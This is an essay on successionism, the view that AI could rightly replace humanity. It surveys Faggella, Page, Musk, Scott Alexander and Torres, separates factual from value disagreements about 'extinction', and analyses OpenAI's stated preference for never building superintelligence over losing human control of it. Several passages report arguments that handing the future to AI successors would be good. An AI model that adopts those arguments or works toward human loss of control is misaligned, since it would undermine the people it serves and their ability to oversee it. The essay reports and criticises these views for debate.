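Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life from Earth, which need not be human. If AI systems killed every human and then flourished for a billion years, intelligent life from Earth would still have survived. Most people would still see this as the worst crime in history. Successionists, who think AI is humanity's rightful heir, believe that a handover to the right machines would be a success.

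Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls such an heir a "worthy successor". He organised a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that when one participant suggested AI could simply remain a tool, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In a podcast series that includes The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, Faggella asks which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future.

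Successionists reason that humans matter because of what they can feel, understand and do. If machines could do all of this far better, they might matter more, and keeping control merely because we are human would be a kind of favouritism. Agar reasons the same way about post-persons, but successionists welcome the outcome that alarms him. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* recalls that at a birthday party for Musk in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life as the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that the few people who hold such beliefs have great influence.

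Musk now sounds closer to Page than he once did. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Altman had used the same image in 2017 for a fate he hoped people could avoid by merging with machines. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk didn't quite say that, since a bootloader normally stays on the computer after the main system has started, though it no longer does anything important. He has also called human consciousness a rare "light" in the universe, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, and he wanted to settle Mars partly to protect it. But even if he wants humans to survive, his metaphor implies that their main job is finished once superintelligence arrives.

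Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an heir to humanity is worthy. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, looks for consciousness, many distinct individuals instead of a single hive mind, and art, philosophy and curiosity. But a machine could write philosophy without feeling anything, and if such machines replaced humanity, the result would be Bostrom's uninhabited society. If conscious heirs were worth ten times as much as humanity's own future and unconscious heirs were worth nothing, maximizing expected value would favour replacement once the chance of consciousness passed 10%. That would mean accepting an almost 90% chance of losing everything.

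*Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacing humanity with machines, even conscious and happy ones. Its author would rather see humanity's actual descendants spread among the planets than hand the future to superior machines, even if that took longer and produced less total good, just as parents would not normally swap their child for a cleverer one. The author makes an exception if human extinction is nearly inevitable, because a worthy AI would then be better than nothing.

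Some readers replied that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should also welcome a faster simulation of the same process. But apes evolved by having children, and no generation had to give up its place to a rival that somebody had built. This argument is stronger for gradual enhancement, in which people change themselves and their children, than for AI that begins as a company's product.

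Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written about human extinction, treats even the gentler versions as extinction. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, describes a plan to hand all power to trustworthy AIs, which would then create a utopia. Torres says that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want this, and asks how the plan's supporters expect the transition to happen. Torres has no survey to support that claim, and some people would surely accept an offer of a much longer life. Still, a small group that replaced humanity without asking would do an enormous wrong, even if its machines turned out to be wonderful.

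Torres also criticises Alexander, who wrote in October that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres interprets him as wanting AI to transform people who choose it into digital beings, and calls this "pro-extinctionist". Torres thinks the future would be lost if it did not include our species, whereas Alexander, like Bostrom in 2002, thinks it would be lost if people could never go beyond their present limits.

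Torres's view has difficulty with a transition in which nobody is killed or loses anything they wanted to keep. Suppose that over three centuries every family freely chose enhancement, until the last unaltered person died of old age among friends. Calling this extinction puts it in the same class as an asteroid strike, although it has no victims. A defender of Torres could reply that competition for jobs would rarely leave the choice so free. That is a good reason to guard against pressure to enhance, but it doesn't show that the enhanced descendants would be a loss.

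### Facts, values and the word "extinction"

People who argue about AI and survival often don't notice what kind of disagreement they are having. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and classified each premise as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. Across 209 conclusions about existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly about what AI will be able to do and about cause and effect. The optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, agree that human extinction is unacceptable.

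Successionists don't share that premise, so more evidence about AI would settle less of their dispute with Torres. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated, compared with fewer than 10% of their claims about present facts. Successionists and their critics therefore disagree about the kind of premise people are most likely to leave out.

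Bostrom and Torres could agree on every detail of a future and still disagree about whether humanity is extinct in it. In one such future, nobody has a biological body in the year 2300. Ten billion uploads remember being human, or have parents who do, and they live well and run their own affairs.

Two terms from Torres's 2023 book *Human Extinction* would clear up that part. "Terminal extinction" means that our species disappears forever, whether or not anything follows it. "Final extinction" means that it disappears without leaving successors. The world of 2300 is a case of terminal but not final extinction. The two sides could then debate the substantive question of whether terminal extinction is bad in itself.

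| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill or subjugate people? | Facts and forecasts | Research on AI and on who controls it |
| Would digital heirs feel anything? | Facts | A test for consciousness, which nobody has |
| Can some people's happiness make up for others' torment? | Values | Argument and compromise |
| Does it matter that the heirs descend from us? | Values | Argument and compromise |
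| Have humans died out if they all became uploads? | The word "extinction" | Separate terms for the two meanings |

Disagreements about facts and values can also mix. Someone who says that a subjugated life is worse than death may believe that such lives are painful, which is a factual claim, or that even a pleasant life is worthless without freedom, which is a value judgment. Showing that the subjects are happy would change the person's mind only if they held the first belief.

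### "We would rather never build superintelligence"

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a ranking of their own on 30 November 2026. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, they want every leading AI company to make the same commitment. Their statement puts three futures in order:

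1. People build superintelligence and stay in control.
2. People never build superintelligence.
3. People build superintelligence and lose control.

Third place seems to include futures in which the machines are kind. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Banks's Culture and Faggella's handover to a worthy successor would then both rank below a world that never built the Culture's Minds. Second place goes to something like the permanent childhood that Alexander considers unacceptable.

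Altman and Brockman don't say whether losing control would be better or worse than extinction. People who can avoid both don't need to know, but they can do that only if never building superintelligence is a real option. If Vinge was right that somebody will always build it, they would have to compare the remaining dangers.

An order of preference also doesn't determine how much risk to take. Suppose never building superintelligence is worth 0 and building it with people in control is worth 1. If losing control is worth −1, building is the better bet whenever the chance of losing control is below 50%. If losing control is worth −99, that chance has to be below 1%. Both sets of numbers fit the statement's order of preference. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so its authors evidently think the risk of continuing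 is acceptable for now.

They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would require proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each one. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and, in Altman's words, "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Augmenting people would then make room for more powerful AI. But if the enhancements ran on AI that their users couldn't understand, people's measured ability could rise while their real control fell.

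In an earlier post, Altman opposed a future in which people do only what AI systems choose to reward. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, the software developer Andrew O'Shei (2026) replies that people have already lost some of the control Altman wants to protect, because programmers who refuse to use AI lose out on jobs and promotions, and OpenAI encourages as much use of its products as possible. He goes too far in saying that this is the future Altman fears, because employers still decide what to reward and voters can still change the rules employers work under. But competition can take away a person's power to refuse even while people are still in charge.

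"Humanity's control" could also mean control by very few humans. If one president or one company's board directed an obedient superintelligence, humans would control the future, but almost everybody alive could still be subjugated. Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent such a concentration of power and that society should decide how far AI may surpass people. Their ranking would protect most people only if it also ranked never building a superintelligence above building one that a few people control.
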